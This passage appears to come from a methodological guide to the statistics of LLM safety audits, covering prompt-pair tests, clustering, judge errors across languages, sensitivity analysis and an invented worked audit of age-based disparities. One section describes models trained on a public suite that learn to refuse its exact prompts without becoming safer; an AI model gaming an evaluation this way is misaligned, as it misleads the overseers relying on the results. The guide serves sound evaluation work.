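Dependence may be less of a problem for prompt pairs than these figures suggest. In *Who Gets Named*, clustering by prompt made comparisons between different prompts less precise, but it made comparisons between models more precise because every model answered every prompt. The two versions in a prompt pair likewise share the prompt's difficulty, which cancels out of the difference Y. The evaluator should therefore calculate ρ from Y rather than from the failures themselves. Because Y includes the signs, this should be done only after fixing the tree. Unpaired comparisons between topics or languages do not have this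 advantage.

The design effect should also be calculated separately within each group being compared, because pooling the groups counts a real difference between them as clustering. In *Who Gets Named*, the design effect for one contrast was 3.83 within the groups but 5.35 when they were pooled. Statistical models can also underestimate clustering. In an early version of the clustering simulation, a standard mixed model estimated the variance between clusters as zero even though the data were clustered. This can happen when pass/fail data are only weakly clustered.

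All of this requires a record of where each prompt came from. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) counts a prompt, its paraphrases and all responses to them as one unit, which reduces one set of 195 prompt identifiers to 75 units. If a suite has no such records, the evaluator can instead search for prompts with nearly identical wording and group them before looking at any outcomes.

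### Swapping the versions of a whole cluster

Suppose a leaf has 60 discordant pairs from 12 templates, five from each, and the same version always fails in all five pairs from a template. Under the population null hypothesis, the failing version for each template is equally likely to be either one. A one-sided McNemar's test at the 5% level rejects when version A fails in at least 37 of the 60 pairs. Since the failures come in fives, the test rejects whenever A is the failing version for eight or more templates, which has a probability of 19%.

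The evaluator can instead apply the sign-flip test to whole clusters. Let $D_c$ be the sum of Y over all pairs in cluster c. The test compares the observed total with the totals

$$\sum_c s_c D_c,$$

where each $s_c$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Flipping a cluster swaps the version labels of all its pairs at once, so pairs that move together stay together. In the example, at least ten of the 12 templates must now go against A, which happens 1.9% of the time under the null hypothesis. Swapping does not change |Y| for any pair, so the test can follow a tree grown on |Y|. A leaf needs at least five clusters for a one-sided p-value below 0.05, however many prompts they contain.

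This test assumes that swapping the labels of a whole cluster would not change the distribution of its results, which is a stronger condition than equal failure rates in each language. Suppose that one in six wordings makes a disclosure raise refusals in all five translations of a request, while every other wording lowers refusals in one of the five, chosen at random. In each language, the disclosure is equally likely to raise or lower refusals for a new request. But each cluster's total is either +5 or −1, so every cluster with many discordant pairs is positive. |Y| then reveals the direction, as it did for graded scores with equal averages. Keeping one randomly chosen prompt from each cluster before growing the tree avoids the problem but discards most of the data.

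### Translations in different leaves

Clusters can also extend across leaves. If a tree splits by language, the Hindi and English versions of a request go into different leaves. This causes two problems for closed testing when the claims are about new requests.

Dependence between prompts can make the local tests reject too often. If a particular wording affects all translations alike, the same chance pattern appears in every leaf, and Fisher's test and the truncated product count it repeatedly as separate evidence. In the worst case, seven languages have identical p-values, and Fisher's test falsely rejects their intersection hypothesis 18% of the time instead of 5%.

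Bonferroni's test remains valid here. The evaluator can also keep Fisher's product but calculate its p-value by swapping each request's version labels in all languages together and recalculating the product after every round of swaps. This method has more power than Bonferroni's test when several languages have moderate disparities, but it needs the same symmetry as the whole-cluster test.

The other problem is that a cluster with translations in both an affected leaf and an unaffected leaf of the tree can violate the independence condition in the proof by Hsu and colleagues.

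Suppose a suite has ten topics with 100 requests each, in English and Hindi. In English, a disclosure always changes the outcome, so exactly one version of each request fails, and it is equally likely to be version A or version B. In Hindi, version A fails alone on the requests where it fails in English, and the two versions have the same outcome on the rest. Hindi therefore has a disparity and English does not. All English pairs are discordant, so only the Hindi pairs make the total number of discordant pairs differ between topics. The topics with the highest totals are those where, by chance, version A failed most often in English.

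If the tree isolates the topic with the most discordant pairs and the evaluator then divides it by language, the English leaf will contain an unusually large number of failures of A. McNemar's test rejects if at least 59 of 100 discordant pairs are failures of A, and at least one of ten unaffected topics reaches that number 36% of the time. Using Bonferroni as the local test doesn't fix this, because the English leaf's own p-value is invalid.

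The simplest remedy is to let the tree split only on attributes that are constant within a cluster. For translated requests, these include topic and prompt form but not language. Each request then stays in the same leaf as all its translations, so the leaves are independent again. But the evaluator can't make claims about individual languages.

An evaluator who needs such claims can list the languages in advance, or search one part of the suite and test on the other. Each cluster must stay entirely in one part, or the search will already have used information about the test data. The p-values for the languages are then valid but dependent, so Bonferroni's local test is suitable.

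Gui and colleagues' method for controlling the false discovery rate also assumes that matched sets are independent. Translated prompts that violate this assumption could cause even more error in this method, because the visible sign of a Hindi prompt could reveal the hidden sign of its English original.

### Repeated responses and the failures they reveal

Several responses to the same prompt also form a cluster. For a claim about the suite, K independently sampled responses to each version of a prompt give K valid pairs. For a claim about new requests, the evaluator should first average the responses to each version, so that each prompt contributes one difference.

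Evaluators must also state whether they count prompts or responses. Kaur gives the example of Claude 2, for which Anthropic reported that four of 328 prompts led to a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. The 95% interval for the share of such prompts is 0.33% to 3.09%. But the model answered each prompt five times, and Anthropic did not publish the number of harmful responses, so readers cannot calculate how often a user would receive one.

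The two counts can differ widely. If each response to a prompt fails independently with probability p, the probability of no failures in N responses is $(1-p)^N$. For p = 2%, this is 90% with five responses and 5% with 150. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) tested this on 5,694 prompts from AIRBench, a safety benchmark, collecting five responses to each prompt in one run and 150 in another.

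| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe responses, 5 per prompt | 7.50% | 0.63% |
| Unsafe responses, 150 per prompt | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Prompts with a failure, 5 per prompt | 771 | 84 |
| Prompts with a failure, 150 per prompt | 1,554 | 290 |

Five responses were enough to estimate the overall failure rate, but they did not reveal about half of the Qwen prompts and most of the Gemma prompts that failed in the longer run. Eight of the 84 Gemma prompts that had failed earlier produced no failures in the 150 new responses, possibly because the failures were rare or the judge had mislabelled them.

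Counting the prompts that fail at least once can create an apparent disparity between subgroups with equal failure rates. Suppose that in one language 10% of prompts always fail, while in another every prompt fails 10% of the time. With five responses per prompt, 10% of prompts fail at least once in the first language and 41% in the second. This reflects a real difference in how failures are spread across prompts, but users of both languages receive the same share of unsafe responses. Tests for a disparity should therefore use failure rates, while a search for prompts that can produce a dangerous answer needs many more responses per prompt.

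### Deterministic decoding

At a sampling temperature of 0, the model always chooses the highest-scoring next word. If this makes the responses fully deterministic, it removes the random signs that claims about the suite depend on, and a single discordant pair disproves $H_S$.

In practice, some variation remains because rounding errors can change a response depending on the hardware, the software and the other requests that the server processes at the same time (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026, *When LLMs get significantly worse*). According to *M-GATE* (2026), such changes affect only the few items on which two options score almost equally. This variation is a poor replacement for random sampling, and it could favour one version if versions A and B run on different servers. Evaluators should therefore mix the versions at random across servers and batches.

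Repeating the run does not add the missing randomness. *GYROval* (2026) ran each of 225 scenarios 30 times at temperature 0, and the answers to each scenario were nearly identical. Treating all 6,750 answers as independent would have made the standard errors about 5.5 times too small.

An evaluator can still make claims about new requests at temperature 0, because the randomness comes from the choice of prompts. Kübler and colleagues use McNemar's test in this way, treating the model as a fixed function and the questions as independent draws. The guarantee then depends entirely on how the evaluator chose the prompts, and clustering among them has its full effect.

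Lowering the temperature also changes what the evaluation measures. Suppose a model's first word determines whether it refuses or answers, and it refuses 45% of the time with a disclosure and 15% without it. At temperature 0 it never refuses either version, and the 30-point disparity disappears. If the rates were 55% and 45%, a 10-point disparity would become a 100-point one. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, because it may not work. If failure probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the variance of a single response is 1/4 at either setting, but repeated responses can reduce it only at the normal temperature.

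A simple check is to send a sample of prompts twice in the same version. If the outcomes never differ, the signs are not random. If they do differ, the rate at which they differ shows how much of the discordance in the main comparison comes from sampling alone.

### From the suite to users

The population null hypothesis concerns new prompts written in the same way as those in the suite. These may differ from the requests that users send, because few suites are random samples of real use. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) describes a review of 445 benchmarks in which 27% relied at least partly on convenience sampling, which means using whatever cases were easy to obtain. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

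Kaur compared two public safety benchmarks with 9,089 real user requests. Benchmark prompts had a text similarity of 0.18 with each other but only 0.057 with the real requests. The benchmarks can still be useful, because they are meant to resemble attacks, while the real requests came from ordinary use. But Kaur also points out that even a perfect result on a suite sets no upper limit on the failure rate among users without an assumption linking the suite's prompts to users' requests. All the failures could be on kinds of requests that the suite lacks.

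A suite may contain the right kinds of requests in the wrong proportions. Suppose disclosing a condition raises the refusal rate by 8 percentage points on medical requests and lowers it by 2 points on all others. In a suite that is half medical, the average refusal rate rises by 3 points. If only 20% of users' requests are medical, the average change is 0.2 × 8 − 0.8 × 2 = 0. Medical requests show a disparity in both cases, but people who disclose a condition are refused more often overall only in the suite.

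Uncertainty about the proportions can also push the error rate for claims about averages above its limit. Luschei and Brannath simulated three subgroups with proportions of 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3 and effects of 0, 4 and −1, so that the average effect was zero. Because the usual test did not allow for chance variation in each sample's proportions, the familywise error rate rose to 18–19%, above the 2.5% limit. The effects were very large compared with the noise, so the increase would be smaller in a typical safety evaluation.

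If each hypothesis in closed testing states that no combination of attributes in a subgroup has a disparity, the hypotheses do not depend on how common each combination is. An evaluator can therefore make claims about narrow subgroups first. To make a claim about users overall, the evaluator can compare the suite with a sample of real traffic, weight each subgroup's gap by the subgroup's share of that traffic, and include the uncertainty in those shares. Without traffic data, the evaluator should limit the claim to the suite.

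### Prompts chosen because an earlier model failed

Developers often keep the prompts on which a previous model failed, since these are the most likely to expose problems. The failure rate on such a suite does not estimate the rate on the full set of prompts from which they were selected. Selecting prompts this way can also make a model appear to improve when it has not changed. If a model fails 20% of the time on every prompt and the evaluator keeps only the prompts that failed in a first run, the failure rate on those prompts will drop from 100% to about 20% in a second run.

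For paired comparisons, the effect depends on which version was used to select the prompts. Suppose half of the prompts fail 20% of the time in version A and never in version B, and the other half do the reverse, so there is no disparity on average. If the evaluator keeps only the prompts that failed in version A, they all come from the first half, and new responses to them will show a 20-point disparity. The disparity is real for these prompts, but it comes entirely from the selection. Keeping prompts that failed in either version avoids this bias.

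In every case, the evaluator must test new responses, not the ones that led to the selection. The signs are then valid for claims about the selected suite. Unpaired comparisons also require that testers searched for failures equally intensively in every subgroup. If testers spent a month attacking the model in Hindi and a day in English, the Hindi prompts will be harder.

Selecting questions can reduce the amount of testing needed without reducing its power. Kübler and colleagues recommend removing questions on which two models are unlikely to differ, because only questions on which they do differ affect McNemar's test. On one benchmark, this removed almost half of the questions while keeping most of those on which the models differed. But the gap between the models is larger on the remaining questions than on the full set. If the models differed on 10% of questions and only those were kept,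 a gap of 1 percentage point would become 10 points.

An evaluator can test efficiently and still get an unbiased estimate of the overall failure rate by giving every prompt a known chance of selection. Broadwater and Broadwater trained a model to predict which prompts with no failures in five responses would fail later. For Qwen, 41% of the prompts ranked in the riskiest tenth later failed, compared with 16% of all the prompts ranked. The evaluator could test all of the riskiest tenth and a random tenth of the rest, then count each tested prompt from the rest ten times when calculating the overall rate.

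### Models trained on the suite

If a developer trains a model on a public suite, the model may learn to refuse those exact prompts without becoming safer on similar ones. The tests are still valid for the suite, but they no longer support claims about other requests. A disparity between English and Hindi can disappear from the results because the model now refuses both versions of every harmful prompt in the suite. The results can also show a false disparity if the training data included only the English originals. The model may then refuse those prompts and comply with their Hindi translations, even though it would comply with new English requests just as often as with Hindi ones.

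The most direct check is to write new prompts of the same kinds in every subgroup and compare their failure rates with those on the public suite. A much higher rate on the new prompts suggests that the model has learned the suite. Examining the model's internal activity for signs of memorisation is less reliable at the usual scale. *Excess Separability* (2026) tests one such method and reports limited power with a few thousand items.

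Keeping test data private prevents the problem. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that in July 2026 NIST announced a programme that tests models on datasets their developers cannot access. An evaluator with a smaller budget can leave some clusters unpublished and use them only for the final closed test. Holding back individual prompts from a template is not enough, because a model trained on the template's published prompts has effectively seen the hidden ones too.

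## Judges, labels and edited prompts that treat groups differently

Closed testing limits false claims about the labels it receives. If a judge makes more mistakes for one group than for another, the labels can differ between the groups even when the model treats them alike.

Suppose a model gives unsafe help on 10% of harmful requests in each of two languages. The judge never flags a safe response, but it misses 10% of the unsafe responses in the first language and 40% in the second. The observed failure rates are then 0.10 × 0.90 = 9% and 0.10 × 0.60 = 6%. More data makes this false difference more likely to appear significant. A two-sided test at the 5% level finds a significant difference about 13% of the time with 100 requests per language, 72% of the time with 1,000, and practically always with 10,000. The second language also looks safer, so the developer may focus on the first even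 though the model is equally unsafe in both.

A judge can also flag safe responses. If θ is the true failure rate, s the share of failures the judge catches and f the share of safe responses it wrongly flags, the observed rate is

$$p = \theta s + (1-\theta) f.$$

At a true failure rate of 10%, raising f by one percentage point adds 0.9 points to the observed rate, while lowering s by one point removes only 0.1. When failures are rare, a small difference in the false positive rate therefore changes the observed rate more than an equal difference in s.

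Comparing prompt pairs within one language gives some protection against judge errors. If the judge has the same error rates for both versions of a prompt, equal failure rates still produce equal observed rates, and real gaps are multiplied by s − f. In the example, a 10-point gap between two user descriptions would appear as 9 points in the first language and 6 in the second. This no longer holds if the judge's error rates differ between versions. Hiding the user description from the judge helps, but the two responses may still differ in ways that affect those error rates.

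### How much judges differ between groups

Government AI institutes compared a model judge with human annotators in ten languages (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*). The judge disagreed with the annotators on 18.9% of responses in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French, 6.7% in Korean, and 5% or less in each of the other four languages. These figures count both false alarms and missed failures, which can partly cancel in a failure rate, so they do not show how far off each failure rate was.

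The most common disagreement was over responses that began with a warning and then gave harmful content, which the judge often accepted. In prompt pairs, if a model adds more warnings for users who disclose a mental health condition, the judge may miss more failures in that version.

*Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (Garg, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) checked a refusal judge in five Indian languages by having a native speaker of each review 320 of its labels. Agreement was high in four languages, with Cohen's κ (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) between 0.85 and 0.91, but in Telugu κ was 0.56. The Telugu reviewer rejected 68 labels, 46 of them on just four prompts. If the judge made the same kind of mistake in all 46 cases, those four prompts alone would shift the sample's refusal rate by 14 percentage points. The reviewers could see the judge's labels, which may have made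 them more likely to agree.

Another design gives a judge the same response in several languages, so that the evaluated model's behaviour can't explain a change in the verdict. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) did this with six judges and machine translations into five languages in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*. Claude Haiku 4.5's safety verdicts agreed across languages 94% of the time for topics such as violence and crime, but 80% of the time for automated decisions and advice in regulated fields such as finance. Without human labels, the experiment can't show which verdicts were right, and translation errors may explain some of the changes.

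Some judges do better. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) reports a κ of 0.86 for unsafe compliance, with stable reliability across English, Chinese and text that mixes the two. But the check included only 55 Chinese responses. If 27 of them were unsafe and the judge missed three, the 95% interval for its miss rate would run from about 4% to 28%. A pooled figure is even less informative about any one language. *IndicSafe* (2026), for example, gives a κ of about 0.64 for all its languages and harm categories combined.

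A judge may also fail to return a label. *AfriGuard* (2026) tested candidate judges on African languages and found that up to 70% of judgments on unsafe prompts failed or hit a safety block. An evaluator who drops those cases may be left with the mildest ones and report too low a failure rate.

Most evidence on dialect comes from related systems such as reward models, which score responses by how much people are likely to prefer them. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models were about 4% less accurate at matching human preferences on texts in African American Language than on texts in White Mainstream English.

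For identity, the answer depends on whose judgment counts as correct. All 23 open-weight judges in *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) agreed more with White annotators than with Black or Asian ones. Telling a judge the annotator's demographic profile mainly increased its agreement with the groups it already agreed with more. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) gives weaker evidence. On one dataset, the model disagreed with 38% of the labels from Black evaluators and 23–30% of those from other ethnic groups, but none of the paper's 21 tests for group differences remained significant after a Bonferroni correction.

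Human labels are not always a clear standard either. In the French test suite that Sabadin and colleagues used, native annotators labelled 55% of the contrast cases (harmless messages that resemble hate) as hateful. A judge that agreed perfectly with these annotators would flag most of the cases that the suite labels harmless. Evaluators should therefore decide whose labels to use as the reference before measuring the judge's errors.

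### Correcting the judge with human labels

If the evaluator knows the judge's error rates, solving the earlier equation gives the true failure rate:

$$\theta = \frac{p - f}{s - f}.$$

In the two-language example, 0.09/0.90 and 0.06/0.60 both equal 10%, so the false disparity disappears. The correction requires separate error rates for each language. Using the average catch rate of 75% for both would give 12% and 8%, widening the false gap from 3 points to 4.

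*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a similar problem in a comparison of two models on biology questions. One model was 4.8 points more accurate, but one judge's raw labels put it 12.7 points behind, and a correction that used the same error rates for both models put it 33.0 points behind. The formula also magnifies noise, because its variance grows in proportion to 1/(s − f)², so a judge that barely distinguishes failures from safe responses gives almost useless estimates.

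Prediction-powered inference is usually more stable. People label a random sample of n cases in each leaf, and the evaluator adds the average difference between the human and judge labels to the judge's failure rate for all N cases:

$$\hat\theta = \bar{J}_N + \overline{(H - J)}_n, \qquad \text{variance} \approx \frac{\operatorname{var}(J)}{N} + \frac{\operatorname{var}(H-J)}{n}.$$

Here J is the judge's label and H is the human label. For prompt pairs, people label the responses to both versions, and the difference between those two labels, Y, replaces the single label.

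With 10,000 cases per language, the uncorrected gap in the example is 3 points, with a 95% margin of ±0.7. Correcting it with 200 human labels per language brings the expected gap to zero but widens the margin to ±3.1 points. The judge is still useful, because the human labels alone would give a margin of ±5.9 points. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the human sample, so adding prompts would barely narrow the margin. A margin of ±1 point would require about 4,000 human labels per language.

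Judge scores still need correcting when they agree closely with human scores. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, averaged the scores of six judges on 860 essays about four topics. In a sample, κ between the judges' average and human scores was 0.66, which researchers often call "substantial" agreement. The raw judge scores gave three significant differences among the six pairs of topics, even after Holm's correction. The human scores for all the essays showed no significant difference (p = 0.47), and neither did a corrected test that used 30 human scores per topic (p = 0.31). In a simulation with pass/fail labels, the false positive rate was about 37% even with a κ of 0.81.

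Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels per condition. This is often too few for a safety audit, because 30 responses with a 10% failure rate contain only about three failures. Judge errors are hardest to correct in small leaves. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) proposes a way to correct judges group by group, but warns that the method's guarantees weaken for rare groups.

The sample must be random within each leaf. Checking only the responses that the judge flagged would find false positives but no missed failures. Checking only the discordant pairs isn't enough either, because a pair looks concordant when the judge misses its only failure. Errors in the human labels also distort the estimates of the judge's errors, as *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out.

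Correcting the labels in each leaf does not fully fix a tree grown on |Y|. If the judge catches more failures in version A, a discordant pair is more likely to count against A, so the size of the difference helps predict its direction. In that case, the safest approach is to test the leaves on a new batch of responses and correct the labels in that batch.

### Attributes that leak outcomes or misplace users

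The attributes that define the leaves can also cause false claims. Evaluators should record these attributes before the model responds, because an attribute based on the responses lets the outcomes affect how the leaves are defined.

Suppose a model refuses 20% of the prompts in each version of 1,000 prompt pairs, with refusals independent between versions and no true disparity. A classifier assigns topics after reading the response to version A, and it labels a prompt "sensitive" whenever that response is a refusal. This puts about 200 pairs in the sensitive group. The model refused version A in all of them and version B in about 40, so the remaining 160 or so discordant pairs all suggest a disparity against A. The other 800 or so pairs suggest the opposite, because the model refused B in about 160 of them and A in none.

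Hiding the signs from the tree doesn't help. The tree still splits on this attribute immediately, because about 80% of the sensitive pairs are discordant, compared with 20% of the rest. Closed testing then confirms two large disparities in opposite directions, although neither exists. Weaker leaks can occur when a program tags whole conversations or when people assign topics after reading the answers. To prevent them, the evaluator can classify only the part of the prompt that both versions share.

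In audits of real conversations, evaluators may also have to infer a user's language, age or race, and errors usually make the groups look more alike. Suppose that a disclosure raises the refusal rate by 10 percentage points in Hindi and has no effect in English. If 20% of the prompts labelled Hindi are really English, the measured effect in that subgroup falls to 8 points. If 10% of the prompts labelled English are really Hindi, an effect of 1 point appears in that subgroup, and a large enough test will detect it. Rejecting the hypothesis of no effect is correct for the prompts labelled English, but it would be wrong to conclude that the disclosure changes refusals in English.

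Name-based tools for inferring race can make much worse errors than misplacing ten per cent of a group. Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026), in *Who Gets Counted?*, measured such errors with 19,998 North Carolina voters who had reported their own race. When the researchers assigned each voter the race that a tool rated most likely, every tool understated the gap between White and Black voters in Democratic registration, by 36% to 65%.

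Missing labels can push a gap the other way. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave a usable answer for only about half of the voters and was especially likely to leave out older Black voters. Its labels overstated the age gap between White and Black voters by 6.0 years, when the true gap was 4.3 years. Filling in the missing labels with another tool removed the error from selection but not the error from misclassification. Evaluators who build their own prompt pairs avoid this problem for the user description because they write it themselves.

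### Edits that change more than identity

An edit meant to change only the user's identity can also change a prompt's length, register or apparent purpose. The mental health comparison, for example, added a sentence to only one version, so part of its effect could come from the extra length or from mentioning any personal detail. A third version with a neutral sentence of similar length would help separate these explanations.

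If every pair of prompts uses the same two names to signal race, the evaluator can't separate the effect of race from associations with those particular names, however many requests the suite contains. It is better to draw many names for each group and treat prompts that share a name as a cluster. Explicit group labels avoid this problem but can give different results. *Safer for Whom?* (2026) cites earlier work in which the choice between names and labels changed both the size and the direction of the measured bias.

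Rewriting a prompt in a dialect is harder still, because the new wording may be unnatural or mean something slightly different. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reduces this risk by keeping only examples that annotators found natural and on which predictions were stable. In a safety audit, filtering for stability using the tested model's own responses would let the outcomes influence which prompts are included. Evaluators can instead ask speakers of the dialect, before the test, whether both versions make the same request and sound equally natural.

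The edit can also affect the judge's verdict by changing the style of the response. A casual prompt may get a casual answer, and Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that rephrasing a response in a different register or length changed some safety verdicts. Human labels for both versions can reveal this problem.

Controlled tests can show that a disclosure in the prompt changed a model's response, but they cannot settle whether the change is justified. For example, a disclosure of suicidal thoughts changes the likely purpose of a question about medication doses, so a careful model should perhaps answer it differently.

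### How much hidden bias a finding can withstand

Evaluators can rarely measure every such bias exactly, but they can use Paul Rosenbaum's sensitivity analysis to calculate how large a hidden bias would have to be to explain a finding. Lee and colleagues used it in the hospital study.

The sensitivity parameter Γ is the largest factor by which hidden bias may tilt the odds on which version fails in a discordant pair. With no bias, Γ is 1 and the odds are even. Under the null hypothesis, the probability that the failure belongs to version A then lies between

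$$\frac{1}{1+\Gamma} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{\Gamma}{1+\Gamma}.$$

If version A failed in x of n discordant pairs, the one-sided p-value is at most

$$\sum_{k=x}^{n} \binom{n}{k} \left(\frac{\Gamma}{1+\Gamma}\right)^k \left(\frac{1}{1+\Gamma}\right)^{n-k}.$$

When Γ = 1, this is the exact McNemar test. The evaluator calculates the bound for each leaf and runs closed testing on the bounds. Closed testing still has strong control for any bias up to Γ, because the limit on the odds applies to every discordant pair, whichever leaf the tree puts it in.

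With no hidden bias, closed testing rejected three of the hospital study's five leaves. The table shows how these claims disappear as Γ increases.

| Γ | Largest share of discordant deaths in conventional hospitals without an effect | Bound, leaf 1 | Bound, leaf 2 | Bound, leaf 5 | Leaves rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 50.0% | 0.008 | below 0.001 | 0.013 | 1, 2 and 5 |
| 1.05 | 51.2% | 0.019 | 0.001 | 0.062 | 1 and 2 |
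| 1.10 | 52.4% | 0.042 | 0.003 | 0.184 | 2 |
| 1.17 | 53.9% | 0.099 | 0.015 | 0.479 | none |

At Γ = 1.17, leaf 2 would still be significant in a single test. But closed testing does not find an effect in leaf 2 specifically, because it would also have to reject the hypothesis that leaves 2, 3 and 4 all have no effect. Of those three leaves, only leaf 2 has a p-value below the truncated product's cutoff of 0.10, and the combined p-value is about 0.064. Closed testing still rejects the hypothesis that leaves 1 and 2 both have no effect, so at least one of them has an effect. At Γ = 1.18, it rejects no hypotheses.

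A hidden trait could produce a bias of 1.17 if it doubled the odds of having surgery at a conventional hospital and raised the odds of death by just over 60%. For the same patients, the evidence on intensive care use was much stronger. With the same tree, closed testing found lower use at the magnet hospitals in all five leaves up to Γ = 1.5, and in leaf 2 up to Γ = 1.8.

A larger sample can help a finding withstand more bias, but only up to a limit set by the true odds ratio in the discordant pairs. As the number of pairs grows, the test can eventually reject at any Γ below that ratio, but not above it. Leaf 5 has an estimated odds ratio of 1.18, so if that estimate is accurate, its finding could not withstand a Γ above 1.18 however many pairs were collected.

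For prompt pairs, the judge's error rates suggest a value for Γ. Suppose that both versions really fail equally often, but the judge records failures at rates a and b. The odds then tilt by

$$\Gamma = \frac{a(1-b)}{b(1-a)}.$$

If the two languages in the opening example were translations of the same requests, a would be 9%, b would be 6%, and Γ would be 1.55. Strictly, Γ has to cover every pair, and a request that always produces a failure in both languages would raise it to 6. False positives can also make Γ large. If the model never fails but the judge wrongly flags 2% of responses in one version and 1% in the other, Γ is about 2. Seemingly small differences in a judge's accuracy can therefore create more bias than the hospital findings could withstand.

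The mental health result for Claude Opus 4.5 is also fragile. Of the 28 discordant pairs, 21 went against the user who disclosed a condition. The two-sided p-value, calculated by doubling the bound, rises above 0.05 at a Γ of about 1.23. A judge would create a bias of that size if it recorded refusal rates of 40% and 35% when the true rates were equal.

A neutral edit can help the evaluator choose Γ for the effect of length. If adding an irrelevant sentence produces 100 discordant pairs, 55 of them against the longer version, the estimated tilt is 1.2, with an upper 95% limit of about 1.8. Setting Γ to the upper limit allows for uncertainty in the estimate. The evaluator should choose Γ from separate data before testing the leaves, since they may otherwise be tempted to pick a value at which their preferred claim survives.

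Γ cannot correct every measurement problem. In the leakage example, all the discordant pairs in the sensitive group count against version A, so no finite Γ would explain them. Γ also cannot identify the users a classifier misplaced or supply outcomes for unlabeled cases. The bound treats pairs as independent, so it does not cover a judge that repeats one mistake on every prompt from a template. If the judge misses more failures in the version that is actually worse, increasing Γ makes the disparity harder to detect, and the evaluator needs better labels.

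## A complete audit worked through with numbers

The following audit is invented. A developer wants to know whether its model gives harmful help more readily to older users than to younger ones. The evaluator sends each of 4,000 harmful requests in two versions, one beginning "I am 35 years old" and the other "I am 75 years old". The two sentences have the same length, so length cannot explain a difference.

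### The plan

Before collecting any responses, the evaluator writes down these decisions:

- The outcome is unsafe compliance, which a judge labels pass or fail without seeing the user's age.
- The question is one-sided: does the older user get unsafe help more often? Wang, Xie and colleagues found a gap in this direction for GPT-4o in Chinese legal cases.
- The model answers each version once, in a separate conversation, with its normal random sampling.
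- The tree may use four attributes: topic (12 values), prompt form (direct question or role-play), length (short or long) and whether the request states a purpose.
- The tree predicts discordance and may have at most five leaves, each with at least 300 pairs.
- Each leaf gets an exact McNemar's test, and Holm's method limits the familywise error rate to 5% across all leaves.
- The main claims concern the 4,000 requests in the suite. A second analysis allows for shared templates and asks whether the claims extend to new requests.

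The FDA, the American drug regulator, similarly recommends that sponsors of clinical trials with several outcomes specify every analysis in advance and, at the same time, choose the most powerful suitable correction for multiple testing.

The four attributes define 96 cells with about 42 pairs each. If 6.6% of pairs are discordant, a cell has fewer than three discordant pairs on average. That is too few for any test, so the evaluator needs a tree.

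### What the tree found

The tree first separates direct questions (4.0% discordant) from role-plays (10.9% discordant), then splits both groups by topic. With its default settings, rpart would have stopped after the first split, because each later split removes less than 0.5% of the squared deviations. The plan replaced that stopping rule with limits on the number and size of the leaves.

Only now does the evaluator look at which version failed in each discordant pair.

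| Leaf | Pairs | Only older user got unsafe help | Only younger user did | Gap | 99% interval | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Direct questions, other topics | 1,600 | 22 | 18 | 0.3 points | −0.8 to 1.3 | 0.318 |
| 2. Direct questions about medicines | 900 | 42 | 18 | 2.7 points | 0.5 to 4.9 | 0.0013 |
| 3. Role-plays, other topics | 700 | 50 | 40 | 1.4 points | −2.1 to 4.9 | 0.171 |
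| 4. Role-plays about medicines | 500 | 33 | 17 | 3.2 points | −0.4 to 6.8 | 0.016 |
| 5. Role-plays about fraud | 300 | 16 | 8 | 2.7 points | −1.5 to 6.9 | 0.076 |

Each of the five intervals has a confidence level of 99%, so that together they have a level of about 95%. The calculation assumes that the leaves were fixed in advance.

Holm's method compares the smallest p-value, 0.0013, with 0.05/5 = 0.01 and rejects the null hypothesis for direct questions about medicines. It then compares the next smallest, 0.016 for medicine role-plays, with 0.05/4 = 0.0125 and stops because 0.016 is larger. The audit therefore supports one claim. If the medicine role-plays had split 34 to 16 instead of 33 to 17, their p-value would have been 0.008 and the audit would have supported two claims.

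The table of intersections shows where the different forms of closed testing disagree.

| Leaves in the intersection | Bonferroni | Simes | Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.0003 |
| 1, 3, 4, 5 | 0.066 | 0.066 | 0.014 |
| 1, 3, 4 | 0.049 | 0.049 | 0.029 |
| 1, 4 | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0.033 |
| 1, 3, 5 | 0.227 | 0.227 | 0.089 |

To claim a disparity for medicine role-plays (leaf 4), the evaluator must reject every intersection that includes leaf 4. Neither Bonferroni's test nor Simes' test rejects {1, 3, 4, 5}. Leaf 4 has the only small p-value in that set, and multiplying it by four gives 0.066. Fisher's test also uses the moderate evidence from the fraud role-plays and gives a p-value of 0.014 for the same set. Its largest p-value for any intersection that includes leaf 4 is 0.033, so closed testing with Fisher's test rejects leaf 4 as well as leaf 2.

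### Why the evaluator cannot switch tests now

Fisher's test would have been a legitimate choice because the five leaves share no prompts and their p-values are independent under the null hypothesis. An evaluator who had planned to use it could report both disparities with the same 5% limit. But this evaluator planned to use Holm's method, and would be considering Fisher's test only because it would allow one more claim.

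Heller (2011), in *Discussion of "Multiple Testing for Exploratory Research"*, warns that a test chosen after looking at the results is no longer valid on the same data but can be used on data from a follow-up study.

There were many other ways to gain the second claim:

- Pooling the discordant pairs in each intersection, instead of combining p-values, would reject leaf 4 with an adjusted p-value of 0.022.
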